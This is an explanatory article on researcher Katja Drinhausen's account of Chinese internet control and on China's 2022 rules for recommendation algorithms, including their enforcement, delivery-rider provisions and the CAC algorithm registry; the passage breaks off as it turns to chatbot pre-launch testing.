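# Katja Drinhausen and China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

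## Who Katja Drinhausen is and how she explains Beijing's control of the internet

Katja Drinhausen researches Chinese law and politics. She heads the Politics and Society program at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, and writes about how the Chinese Communist Party governs through law and digital technology. Much of her work concerns what people in China may say online and who removes banned content. Since 2022, Beijing has extended its control of the internet to algorithms through two regulations. The recommendation provisions cover software that picks what users see, and the deep synthesis rules cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes.

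Drinhausen studied Sinology in Leipzig and Erlangen-Nuremberg and holds a master's degree in international law from the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. She then did research and managed projects in Beijing for the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation, where she followed Chinese law, governance and civil society. According to MERICS's *Katja Drinhausen*, she researches how Chinese law and government are developing, including social credit and other digital tools of rule, as well as human rights and the state's treatment of minorities. In 2018, after twelve years in China, she decided to leave for good. In an October profile, Table.Media's *Katja Drinhausen* (2022), she said that the room for debate had kept shrinking since Xi Jinping, the party and state leader, took office. In the late 2000s, by contrast, online discussion in China had been booming.

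Drinhausen appears to have said nothing in public about either regulation, whether in MERICS's briefs and podcasts or in the German and English press. Vincent Brussee, one of her co-authors, discussed the draft recommendation provisions in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* and called them in many ways an example for the European Union and other regions. Nothing indicates whether she shares his opinion. How the two regulations fit her thinking must therefore be inferred from her wider writing, above all from a chapter she published in 2021.

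### The regulator and the companies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the Chinese internet, is as much a party body as a government one. The web page for its deep synthesis rules, Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), has the name of a party office in its title and the name of a state agency, the State Internet Information Office, above the regulation, but both names refer to the same organization. Researchers use the term "party-state" for the Communist Party and the government it directs, taken as one system. This arrangement lets the CAC pursue the party's aims for public opinion with a state regulator's power to issue binding rules.

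The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led the drafting of both regulations. The recommendation provisions took effect in March 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank that studied the filing system they created. The deep synthesis rules followed on 10 January 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Government to Regulate Deepfake Technology* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later grouped the two with the CAC's rules on generative AI and facial recognition.

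Companies do much of the daily work of censorship. The government holds each company responsible for policing what appears on its service, an arrangement specialists call platform responsibility. Operators must censor on their own initiative and follow the guidelines of the party's central propaganda department, according to MERICS's *Debatten jenseits der offiziellen Regierungslinie* (2022), a German-language report on Chinese public debate. People who start a group on the messaging app WeChat face criminal liability for content that threatens "national security" or "public order", and the authorities urge ordinary users to report illegal information to the CAC.

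In June 2022, on the eve of the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the popular livestreamer Li Jiaqi showed his viewers a piece of chocolate cake shaped like a tank. Li probably did not know its significance. Content moderators took the cake for an allusion to the crackdown and censored him, which apparently made many viewers curious enough to look for the event that the censors wanted them to forget. Because moderators are held responsible for what they miss, they have good reason to censor doubtful material even when doing so draws more attention than the material itself.

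### Four claims about control

Drinhausen's fullest account of the system is the chapter that she wrote with John Lee. It came out in June 2021, nine months before the recommendation provisions took effect, in a MERICS volume for the party's centenary, Drinhausen, Huotari and colleagues' *The CCP's Next Century* (2021). Drinhausen and Lee, in *The CCP in 2021*, start from Bill Clinton's prediction that controlling the internet would be like "nailing jello to a wall". The party managed it, they argue, and used the same network to drive economic growth. A good part of the chapter concerns chips, export controls and China's wish to depend less on foreign technology. What remains, on control at home, comes down to four claims:

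- Access to the market depends on compliance, so platforms police themselves.
- Content control aims above all at criticism that spreads fast and could lead to collective action, while the state promotes "positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting content that supports its line.
- Rules on data and privacy bind companies more tightly than the state, which keeps broad security exemptions.
- Control comes with real public benefits, which the party hopes will earn it legitimacy.

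Drinhausen and Lee begin their argument about the market in the mid-2000s, when China gradually began to shut out the big international communication and media platforms. Chinese companies grew in their absence, building inventive products and giving the state a high degree of control over content. To keep its market share, a company must accept party committees on its premises, licensing procedures and content review. Drinhausen and Lee conclude that these pressures lead platforms to govern themselves in the direction the party wants. They argue that the pressures also affect product design, resulting in services that allow only for "controlled civic engagement". New social media rules from January 2021 again left implementation to the platforms.

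All of this is plausible, but Drinhausen and Lee's chapter lists the means of control without showing in detail how any of them works, and it gives no example of a company that resisted and lost its license. A better illustration appears in *China's fragile online spaces for debate*, a report that Drinhausen and colleagues at MERICS and the University of Trier published four years later, in February 2025. When a ban on TikTok loomed in the United States that winter, American users moved in large numbers to the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, and the company scrambled to hire censors who could read English. The report leaves open whether an official told it to, but a firm that depended on Beijing's goodwill had good reason to act without an order.

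Drinhausen and Lee say the party worries most about criticism of the government that goes viral and then leads to protests or political movements offline. Their main example is the first phase of the Covid-19 outbreak, when the authorities contained online anger over their handling of it. The authorities put no such limits on nationalist outbursts such as calls to boycott international companies. A boycott is also collective action that spreads fast, so the party's alarm must depend on whom people are angry with, not just on how many join in or how fast the anger spreads.

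In the 2025 report, Drinhausen and her co-authors again describe spillover from online discussion into offline action as a key concern of Beijing. They give the example of October 2024, when police turned out in force in Shanghai's nightlife districts and questioned people in Halloween costumes, because partygoers the year before had used their costumes to mock harsh Covid policies and the gloomy economy. The authorities were also mindful of the "White Paper" protests, which had broken out in several parts of the country in 2022.

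Other cases in the same report fit the theory less well. Censors removed years-old critical articles by well-known economists as soon as someone reposted them. Zhu Hengpeng, a deputy director at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, came under investigation for criticizing Xi and his economic policy in private WeChat groups, which are unlikely places to start a movement. If the theory is stretched to include stopping any criticism before it can spread, it covers nearly every act of censorship and no longer helps identify the censors' priorities. It is safer to conclude that fear of collective action explains those priorities, but that censors may also have plainer motives, such as protecting the leader from insult.

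The two texts also differ on who has to supply positive content. In 2021 Drinhausen and Lee wrote of a "healthy internet" in which state actors spread positive energy. By 2025, according to the report, the duty extends to platform companies, media outlets and content creators. Companies therefore have to decide what to put in front of people, which is a different task from deleting posts.

The concern with criticism rests on a very broad idea of national security, which, according to the chapter, includes "cyber and cultural security". The cultural part concerns ideas, and its aim is to cleanse the Chinese internet of anything that might harm the party's hold on power. An unwelcome opinion can thus fall into the same legal category as a hacked power station. In September 2022, Drinhausen wrote a report on national security with Helena Legarda, another contributor to the 2021 volume. The two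 also discussed Beijing's first white paper on the subject, from May 2025, in the MERICS podcast episode *China’s National Security White Paper, with Katja Drinhausen und Helena Legarda*.

This broad definition of security affects privacy law because the state also uses security to justify exempting itself. Drinhausen and Lee write that the party-state sees data, including personal data, primarily as a resource for governing and economic development. Companies and public offices had collected too much data and leaked it, and more than 77 percent of internet users in a 2019 survey said this had affected them. Beijing was responding with its first Personal Information Protection Law and limits on facial recognition and AI. Drinhausen and Lee expected these rules to keep targeting mainly the private sector. Government departments would have to meet higher standards, but they would face looser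 limits than companies on what they could collect and share, and would keep broad exemptions for national and public security.

The chapter was forecasting laws still in the making, so it could offer only limited evidence. Drinhausen's work on the social credit system, a patchwork of files and blacklists that the authorities use to track whether people and organizations obey the law, provides some evidence from a related field. In MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, she and Brussee found that companies were the main target. The system also covered government agencies, mostly through performance assessments and incentives, with few sanctions. Only Party organizations were exempt.

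Drinhausen and Lee also take seriously the benefits of digital services, which foreign coverage of Chinese censorship tends to leave out. More than 460 million people had received a digital social security card, which makes it easier to claim benefits in another region. This matters in a country with over 200 million internal migrants. Online consultations connect patients with doctors in places that have too few. The government wants citizens to appear in person no more than once for an official errand, which saves much time where distances are great. In the countryside, online shopping has brought faster and cheaper access to goods. Drinhausen and Lee think the party hopes these gains will strengthen people's trust in its leadership.

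Drinhausen and Lee document the gains much better than any resulting trust in the party. Their chapter contains no survey of whether a new card or a shorter queue makes anyone think better of the party, and later events undercut its one firm statement on the point. They wrote in 2021 that success against Covid-19 had legitimized widespread surveillance at home. A year later, the lockdowns drew harsh criticism on Chinese social media, and the White Paper protests were mainly about arbitrary Covid restrictions. Benefits of this kind can evidently turn into grievances when the authorities use the same apparatus to keep people indoors.

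Officials also have mixed motives for individual measures. The 2025 MERICS report describes a series of campaigns for a "clear and bright" internet, in which officials go after scams, online gambling and fake traffic, and protect minors and consumers' privacy. They also use these campaigns to crack down on influencers and discussions they dislike. A November 2024 notice from the broadcasting regulator on "micro-dramas", very short serials for the phone, both tackled copyright infringement and steered producers toward party-approved stories. Even if the consumer protection is sincere, it makes the political controls easier to accept.

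### What control costs

Drinhausen and Lee call the system "resource-intensive but effective", but they question the expense. They cite an estimate from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, that the Chinese government spent about 6.6 billion US dollars on censorship in 2020. They argue that the money could have gone to addressing the causes of discontent, such as inequality, rising living costs and gaps in schooling and welfare. They also read the spending as a sign that the party fears what would happen if it could not control its people, despite its propaganda about order in China and chaos in the West.

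The estimated 6.6 billion dollars comes to less than seven dollars for each of China's nearly one billion internet users at the time, hardly enough to repair a welfare system. But the estimate covers only government spending. If platforms do police themselves, companies bear a large share of the total cost, through moderators' wages and products they never launch, and the chapter gives no figure for that share.

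The Chinese state has legal rights to access data and requires companies to store much of it inside China, which makes it hard for Chinese and foreign firms to move data across borders. Pilot schemes in free-trade zones only partly relieve the problem. The security exemptions that serve the party at home have also made foreign governments suspicious of Huawei, ZTE and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Drinhausen and Lee did not expect Beijing to resolve the conflict between control and openness by 2035.

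They also described the surveillance system as uneven. Automation in many projects was still low, especially where local authorities had built part of the system themselves, and much of the work relied on police, party officials and neighborhood workers typing in what they saw. Drinhausen and Brussee had found social credit similarly uneven in the MERICS study. It involved 47 institutions, its rules were spread across thousands of documents, and "credit" had no clear legal definition. From 2019 the central government began to unify the system, with common procedures for blacklisting, a narrower definition of serious offenses and work on a national law. It also wanted to keep some local flexibility, and Drinhausen and Brussee expected the unevenness to last for years.

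## The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms: content control and user rights

A recommendation algorithm is software that uses people's past behavior to predict what they will want to see, buy or do next. Xiong Jie, an IT specialist, explains the principle with dice in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translation of an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. Anyone who has rolled twenty sixes in a row expects another six, whatever the textbook odds. An app similarly bases its predictions on thousands of details about its users, such as age, region, phone model, purchases and the posts they liked. In the simplest systems, each detail has a weight, and an engineer can see which ones mattered. Deep learning systems pass the data through many layers of calculation, and even their engineers often cannot explain why a particular item was recommended.

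Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has put an animated demonstration of its recommendation system online. According to Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*, the software retrieves a batch of candidates from a hundred million or more new posts a day. It scores them on how well they match the user and the time of day, ranks them, and mixes in some at random so that the feed does not become too uniform.

Chinese content control had long meant removing information and producing propaganda. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, wrote in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that the recommendation provisions were the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to govern the order in which content appears. He argued that selection matters far more than it used to because there is so much material online.

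The CAC published the draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The final text followed on 4 January 2022 and took effect on 1 March. The CAC issued it jointly with the market regulator and the ministries for public security and for industry and information technology, according to Inside Privacy (2022), a law firm's blog. Article 3 puts the CAC in charge of overall coordination.

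DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) is a full English translation of the final text, which has 35 articles. Article 2 covers five kinds of algorithm used to provide online services in mainland China: those that generate content, personalize it, rank it, filter search results or dispatch work. The same rules therefore apply to video feeds and courier dispatch systems. They don't apply to government bodies' own algorithms, as Creemers noted of the draft. Drinhausen and Lee had made a similar point about privacy law.

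### What platforms must promote and suppress

Article 6 requires platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread positive energy. Vincent Brussee, Drinhausen's co-author on social credit, explains the reasoning in CHOICE's *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China’s Online Ecosystem*. Since 2019 the authorities have sorted online information into three classes, though the boundaries between them are unclear. Illegal information ranges from sexually explicit material to anything that harms "national security", and people who spread it can face criminal charges. Negative information, such as vulgar or sensational posts, rarely gets an ordinary user into trouble, but a platform that fails to resist it can lose its license. Positive information reflects well on the party or on Chinese culture, and platforms have to promote it. Brussee argues that deletion alone cannot do this, because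 it leaves a gap that other content has to fill.

Several articles turn this scheme into engineering tasks. Under Article 9, platforms must keep databases of features that identify unlawful and harmful content. They must also stop transmitting unlawful material at once, delete it, keep records and report it to the authorities. Article 10 forbids them from recording unlawful or harmful keywords as a user's interests. Article 11 requires them to let staff intervene manually and to show approved content prominently on front pages and in trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. Article 13 limits news to state-authorized outlets and bans algorithmically generated fake news.

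Article 14 bars platforms from using algorithms to fake likes, suppress information or manipulate trending lists in order to influence public opinion. This resembles consumer protection, but in effect it only stops companies from manipulating the lists for their own ends, because Article 11 requires them to intervene in the same lists in favor of the party's official line.

Weibo, a microblogging platform, shows how a company can meet this demand. Its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said at a forum in March 2025 that 96 percent of the current-affairs topics on its trending list in 2024 came from media outlets (李, 雷 and 周, 2025, *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*). Weibo lets these outlets label their posts, for example as "refuting rumors" or "official response", and uses the labels to give original items more weight in recommendations. Wang had good reason to boast of the figure because a CAC bureau hosted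 the forum, but the method he described is specific enough to be credible.

Officials could already get an article onto a front page without the provisions. In *How China Wants to Tame Tech’s Use of Algorithms* (Schoenmakers, 2021), Creemers describes a constant stream of instructions to media organizations, often by phone, on what to prioritize. He thinks the provisions give this practice a legal basis and a clear procedure. He said Xi wants to rule through law partly to centralize power and discipline the bureaucracy, not to constrain the state.

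### What users can demand

A separate chapter covers users' rights. Article 16 requires platforms to tell people clearly that they use an algorithm and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Under Article 17, they must offer either recommendations not based on a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users can also choose or delete the tags that platforms use to target them. If an algorithm has a major influence on someone's interests, the platform must give that person an explanation.

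Other articles protect particular groups. Platforms may not push content to minors that encourages dangerous stunts, or use recommendations to get them addicted to the internet (Article 18). They must adapt services to older people's needs and watch for fraud against them (Article 19). Companies that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest and improve the algorithms that assign orders and set wages, hours and rewards (Article 20). Article 21 forbids charging customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's discussion of the draft, described how shopping sites did this by charging more to returning customers, owners of expensive phones and people whose purchases suggested a large budget.

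The draft rules barred platforms from using "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the authorities removed this protection from the final version.

For breaches of some articles, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correction. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they must suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (Article 31). The draft had set the maximum fine at 30,000 yuan, then about 4,600 dollars, which Creemers called "pocket change" for a company like Alibaba. The new maximum is still small for a company that size. A suspension would do far more harm to a company with a busy feed. For breaches of other articles, Article 32 refers officials to other applicable laws and rules.

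| Duty | Article | Fine in the provisions themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending | 8 | Yes |
| Notice of how recommendations work | 16 | Yes |
| Off switch and control of tags | 17 | Yes |
| Channel for complaints | 22 | Yes |
| Positive energy; approved content on prominent pages | 6, 11 | No, other rules apply |
| Protection of minors and older people | 18, 19 | No, other rules apply |
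| Workers' pay, rest and hours | 20 | No, other rules apply |
| No unreasonable price differences | 21 | No, other rules apply |

The duty to spread positive energy also carries no fine under the 2022 rules, so the division does not simply favor control over rights. How much a duty matters therefore depends on how strong the other rules are. They are strong for content but weak for delivery riders, because most riders have no employment contract with the platform.

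### Switching off

Suppose a woman in Chengdu has lately watched many clips about layoffs on Douyin, and the app shows her more of them. She can look up the general principles of the system and delete a tag such as "job hunting", but that may change little. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing for DigiChina about the draft rules, noted that explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin chooses videos. The clips a person watches, how long she watches them and the accounts she follows matter at least as much, and it is hard to see how the app could display all that in a form she could edit.

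So she turns personalization off. Douyin must now stop tailoring her feed, and it no longer keeps showing her the clips about layoffs. Toner doubted that many people would want this, since recommendations are the main attraction of such an app. When Xiong turned personalization off on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, he counted no more than three new items a day on its selection page, among answers that were many days old. He suspected the company of limiting new items so that users would turn personalization on again. Although he works in IT and was looking for the switches, he also needed some time to find them in several large apps. He suggested that platforms should have to ask for express consent before personalizing feeds, as European law requires for cookies.

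Turning off personalization does not reduce the state's influence on her feed. Douyin still has to rank the videos, and ranking is one of the five kinds of algorithm in Article 2, so the duties on positive energy and unlawful content still apply. Article 11 also still applies to the front page, the trending list and the pop-ups. If censors have removed a clip about layoffs, it does not come back. Without her tastes to go by, Douyin may even rely more on officially approved material, but this is a guess, because Xiong counted the items and did not examine their political slant. The state also influences her feed if she leaves personalization on, because Article 10 bars the app from recording a subject as one of her interests if the authorities class it as harmful.

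Douyin may still keep users' data. Article 17 limits how platforms use personal characteristics for recommendations but does not require them to erase users' viewing histories, while Article 28 requires companies to keep network records as the law demands and to give inspectors technical and data support. The rules give users some useful protection from Douyin's commercial interest in keeping them watching, but no say over what the party wants them to see.

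### The delivery riders

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), published by the Carnegie Endowment, traces the history of the clause on workers. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost 98 percent of China's food delivery market and competed on speed. Their algorithms assigned orders and set deadlines. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, "Delivery Workers Trapped in the System", based on dozens of interviews and on research by Chinese sociologists. It reported that riders sped and ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness, and that one had seen a colleague dismembered in an accident. The apps gave riders routes that went against traffic and, on the map, through walls.

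The article drew more than three million views on Weibo within a month. State media reprinted it and joined the criticism, and a commentary on state television's finance channel called for more oversight. The companies responded the day after publication. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers offer to wait five minutes longer, which many people saw as passing the problem on to customers. In *Reining in the Giants?*, published in Asian Labour Review, Aidan Chau and Caitlin Schultz of China Labour Bulletin, a labor rights group in Hong Kong, report that a few months later Ele.me offered 2,000 yuan to the family of a rider who had died, then paid 600,000 after another outcry.

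In July 2021 the market regulator, the CAC and five other bodies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" and to adopt a "moderate" one with looser time limits. They also took up other complaints from the article, such as pay below the minimum wage and missing insurance. The draft recommendation provisions followed a month later, with a vaguely worded clause on algorithms that dispatch work. Because of that clause, Meituan and Ele.me had to file with the algorithm registry. Both stressed in their filings how they had lengthened delivery times, and Meituan said it shows customers the longest of four estimates. An employee of one of the companies told Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority.

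Drinhausen and Lee's claim that control comes with public benefits fits this outcome but explains less well how it came about. Their examples, such as digital social security cards and online doctors, are services the state chose to provide. The riders got their clause after journalists, academics and an angry public made their treatment a scandal. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment again used the case to show how people outside the party-state had brought their own concerns into the debate on AI policy.

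The influence had narrow limits. Beijing was already turning against its large technology companies and would soon stop the share sale of Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate. Sheehan and Du think the same article might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier. They also have no evidence from the officials who wrote the clause, so the CAC might have covered dispatch algorithms anyway. When riders tried to organize strikes, police detained them. Chen Guojiang, who had brought Beijing riders together in online chat groups, was arrested in February 2021 for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". As Drinhausen and Lee's claim about collective action would suggest, the authorities let people read about the riders' misery but did not let them act on it together.

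The case therefore shows that their account of benefits needs correcting. As long as public anger suits the party's plans and stays unorganized, it can put a grievance on the state's agenda and help determine which benefits people get, but the party still decides how much to concede.

### Two predictions and four years of enforcement

Observers disagreed from the start about the value of these rights. In *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, Bundtzen (2022) argued that users' choices would stay within the limits of "positive energy", meaning the party's position. She also warned that officials could use tags, keywords and logs to monitor the public mood. Her article, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, mistakenly includes the ban on discriminatory tags, which had been dropped from the final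 text. This error makes the provisions look slightly more favourable to users than they are, but it does not weaken her argument.

*China's regulations on algorithms* (2023), published by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES), which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, was more hopeful. It expected platform workers to gain because companies would have to be open about how algorithms manage people and involve "social stakeholders" in designing them. Article 20 contains neither requirement. Workers might invoke the general duties of notice and explanation, but those refer to "users", and couriers may not count as users. The paper also interpreted the provisions as part of an effort to make algorithms socially acceptable and more effective, which resembles Drinhausen and Lee's idea of benefits in exchange for legitimacy.

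Both predictions could come true, because one concerns a news reader and the other a courier. Enforcement began with a campaign that the CAC announced on 8 April 2022 and planned to run until early December. According to DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), companies were to check and correct their own algorithms first. Inspectors would then visit some of them, concentrating on large platforms able to shape opinion or mobilize people, and set deadlines for corrections. The notice mentions the interests of internet users, but its instructions to companies about their algorithms mostly concern positive energy and harmful content. It has no separate item for workers or prices.

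A second campaign, which the four issuing bodies ordered on 12 November 2024, focused much more on users and workers. The lawyer 蔡 summarizes its targets in *清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* as "information cocoons" (feeds that show people only what they already like), manipulated trending lists, harm to gig workers, price discrimination and services that neglected users' interests. According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024), companies had until the end of December to examine themselves, officials checked the results in January, and a final assessment was due by 14 February 2025. CGTN (2024) reported that delivery platforms had to disclose how they estimated delivery times and planned routes, and deal promptly with riders' appeals over delays caused by accidents or bad weather.

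Douyin then added a page where users can review what they have recently watched and adjust their preferences, and Xiaohongshu added a button for getting out of a narrow feed (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*). In May 2025, a CAC official admitted that such features were not working well enough and that recommended content still fell short of public expectations. That August, Beijing's municipal internet regulator ordered platforms to publish the principles and purposes of their algorithms (MLex, 2025, *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules*). Article 16 had required this since March 2022, so the order suggests that some companies had not complied.

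The CAC acted faster and more harshly over trending lists. In September 2025 it penalized Xiaohongshu, Weibo and the video app Kuaishou for filling their lists with celebrity trivia. It also reprimanded Alibaba's UC Browser, partly for listing "extreme and sensitive negative incidents" from unofficial sources, according to Caixin Global (2025). Weibo promised to upgrade its algorithms and highlight topics of public value, China Daily (2025) reported. In Xiaohongshu's case the CAC relied on the older rules for online content, not on the recommendation provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued preliminary findings following investigation into Xiaohongshu platform*. The lack of a fine for Article 11 therefore made little practical difference.

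That autumn the CAC also opened a campaign against pessimistic sentiment online, which covered trending topics and video platforms. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reports that four influencers with tens of millions of followers each lost their accounts within a week. A user who had adjusted her preferences to see more of them could do nothing about it, so Bundtzen has been right about the limits of choice.

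The riders' gains came later and are harder to judge. In 2022 Chau and Schultz assessed the July 2021 labor guidelines, not the recommendation provisions, and found that platforms had become more flexible in unusual conditions such as storms or slow restaurants. Delivery times for ordinary orders, however, had been shrinking since 2016. An injured rider in Beijing went through five legal proceedings in two cities without establishing that any of the companies involved was his employer. Company managers chaired the new riders' unions.

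Since then, Meituan has promised to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025, according to 王's *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (2025). China Daily's *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining* (2025) reports that the official trade union federation announced that 15 of 16 large platforms had completed negotiations over the algorithms that manage their workers, benefiting more than 20 million people. Both the newspaper and the union are state-controlled, and Chau and Schultz's findings raise the question of who represented the workers in these negotiations.

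In April 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that give gig workers the right to know about algorithm rules, help make them and choose among them. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) reported that platforms must consult unions and workers' representatives on pay and estimated task times. In October the labor ministry proposed 54 articles on the same subject. Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* reported that companies would have to explain their algorithms to workers, and that a person would have to review any decision to ban an account or stop sending someone orders. FES had expected something close to this from the 2022 provisions. The ministry still had to propose it in 2026, which suggests that Article 20 alone had not achieved it.

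Minors may also get stronger protection. In September 2026 the CAC published draft rules that would keep them away from addictive online services, social networking with strangers and "virtual intimate relationship services", according to People's Daily Online's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026). Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026) reported that the draft would also restrict algorithms that lure minors into staying online. The CAC defended the draft as in keeping with a worldwide trend, and several countries had already restricted social media for under-16s.

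## The algorithm registry: what companies file and what the regulator learns

The recommendation provisions created the algorithm registry, an online system where companies describe their algorithms to the CAC, because officials have to know that an algorithm exists before they can inspect it. The registry opened on 1 March 2022, the day the provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

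Article 24 requires a filing only from services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that can shape opinion or move people to act together. The wording matches the fear of collective action that Drinhausen and Lee described. The provisions do not define either term, and the first companies to file interpreted them broadly. They registered a parcel service's delivery forecasts and the speech-to-text function of DingTalk, a workplace messaging app, though neither is likely to mobilize people. Some companies may have been cautious. But Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that in practice every AI service open to the Chinese public has to file.

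### What goes into a filing

The 2022 provisions let a company launch a service first and file within ten working days. Under Article 25, in DigiChina's translation, the CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number if the documents are complete. The article does not let officials refuse a number because they dislike the algorithm, although they can order corrections after a separate security assessment. The company must display the number on its website or app, report changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days if it closes the service. If the company gives false information, officials can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, order the same suspension and fine as under Article 31.

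According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), a company first files details about itself, including a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security. It then chooses an algorithm type, describes the algorithm and uploads a report assessing its risks. Finally, it describes the product in which people encounter the algorithm.

The self-assessment report takes the most work. The CAC provides seven templates for it. Five cover personalized recommendation, search, content filtering, ranking, and dispatch. The other two are for companies that offer generative AI to the public and companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Every template has questions about risks and users' rights. A video platform must also explain how it manages content and keeps its recommendations varied, while a delivery company must explain how it evaluates its algorithm's decisions.

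| Part of the filing | Open to the public | For the regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name | Business license, identity papers of the people responsible, signed commitment |
| Algorithm | Name, type, short description | Training data and its sources, use of personal data, self-assessment report |
| Product | Name and purpose | Monthly users, routes to the algorithm, personalization controls, protection of minors |

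Outsiders learned about the confidential part of the filings from the registry's instruction manual. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the manual's screenshots. One shows a form on which companies must name every dataset they used to train the algorithm, give its source and state whether the algorithm processes biometric or other personal information. Another shows where they upload the self-assessment. The screenshots show only the titles of two further sections, on the algorithm's "strategy" and on preventing risks.

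The manual shows what companies have to answer, but not how candid they are or whether anyone at the CAC reads the answers. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over code, and further reporting supported them. This corrected a common belief that a major regulator had gained access to the algorithms themselves, as the technology blog Interconnected wrote in *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* when the first filings appeared. The CAC may still see some code, because companies also owe inspectors technical and data support outside the registry. Pi and colleagues later obtained the self-assessment templates, which fill one of the gaps in the manual, but they could not observe how officials check the answers either.

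### Douyin's entry

The CAC published its first list on 12 August 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*. The law firm Linklaters noted in *China’s first batch of algorithm filings revealed* that the list contained 30 algorithms from 24 companies, all used in consumer services.

*境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022) lists Douyin's recommendation algorithm in a single row, number 17. The row contains a filing number, the algorithm's type (personalized recommendation), the company's name (Beijing ByteDance Technology) and three products (Douyin, the video app Xigua and the news app Toutiao). According to the row, the algorithm recommends articles, videos, goods and services based on people's past clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes.

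The entry shows that one filing covers both video and news, and that how long people watch matters as well as what they like. It omits the weight of each signal, the training data, any safeguards against addiction, and what the state requires Douyin to promote or remove. The animated demonstration on Douyin's website explains the ranking much better.

A few other entries are more open about control. Baidu, the search company, registered an algorithm that finds illegal material in users' posts and deals with it. Tencent News said it ranks its top stories using "intervention strategies". Weibo, however, attributed its trending list entirely to what users search for, discuss and share, although Article 11 had required manual intervention since March. Anyone who relied on that entry would mistake the list for a plain measure of public interest.

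The registry's website offered slightly longer descriptions, usually one page with six short answers. Weibo's formula adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussions and shares, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remarked that an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula.

The Internet Governance Project, an American research group, argued in August 2022 that the public entries differ little from what Facebook and YouTube already explain about their own algorithms. It saw the important difference as the CAC's more detailed data and wide discretion to intervene. The manual supports the first point, and the CAC's later penalties over trending lists support the second. According to the BBC's Liang (2022), in *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government*, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet had successfully argued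 in the United States that their algorithms were trade secrets. Chinese companies cannot use that argument to avoid filing, but Article 29 requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, which keeps the details from a company's users as well as its competitors.

Britain's register has the opposite purpose and covers algorithms that government bodies use. It publishes detailed records about them, but no outside body verifies the records and a department faces no penalty for leaving a tool out. China's registry mainly covers companies, though some state organizations also file. In *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 filings on generative AI, Qian found state telecom operators, public hospitals and local governments among those that had filed services for the public. The registry leaves out military research and anything an organization uses only internally.

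### Chatbots and testing before launch

The deep synthesis rules and the 2023 measures on generative AI extended the filing duty to software that creates content. The written procedure is the same as before, but in practice officials added a second, much harder one. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the fullest account. Bit Wise read Chinese legal analyses and, between April and June 2024, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process.

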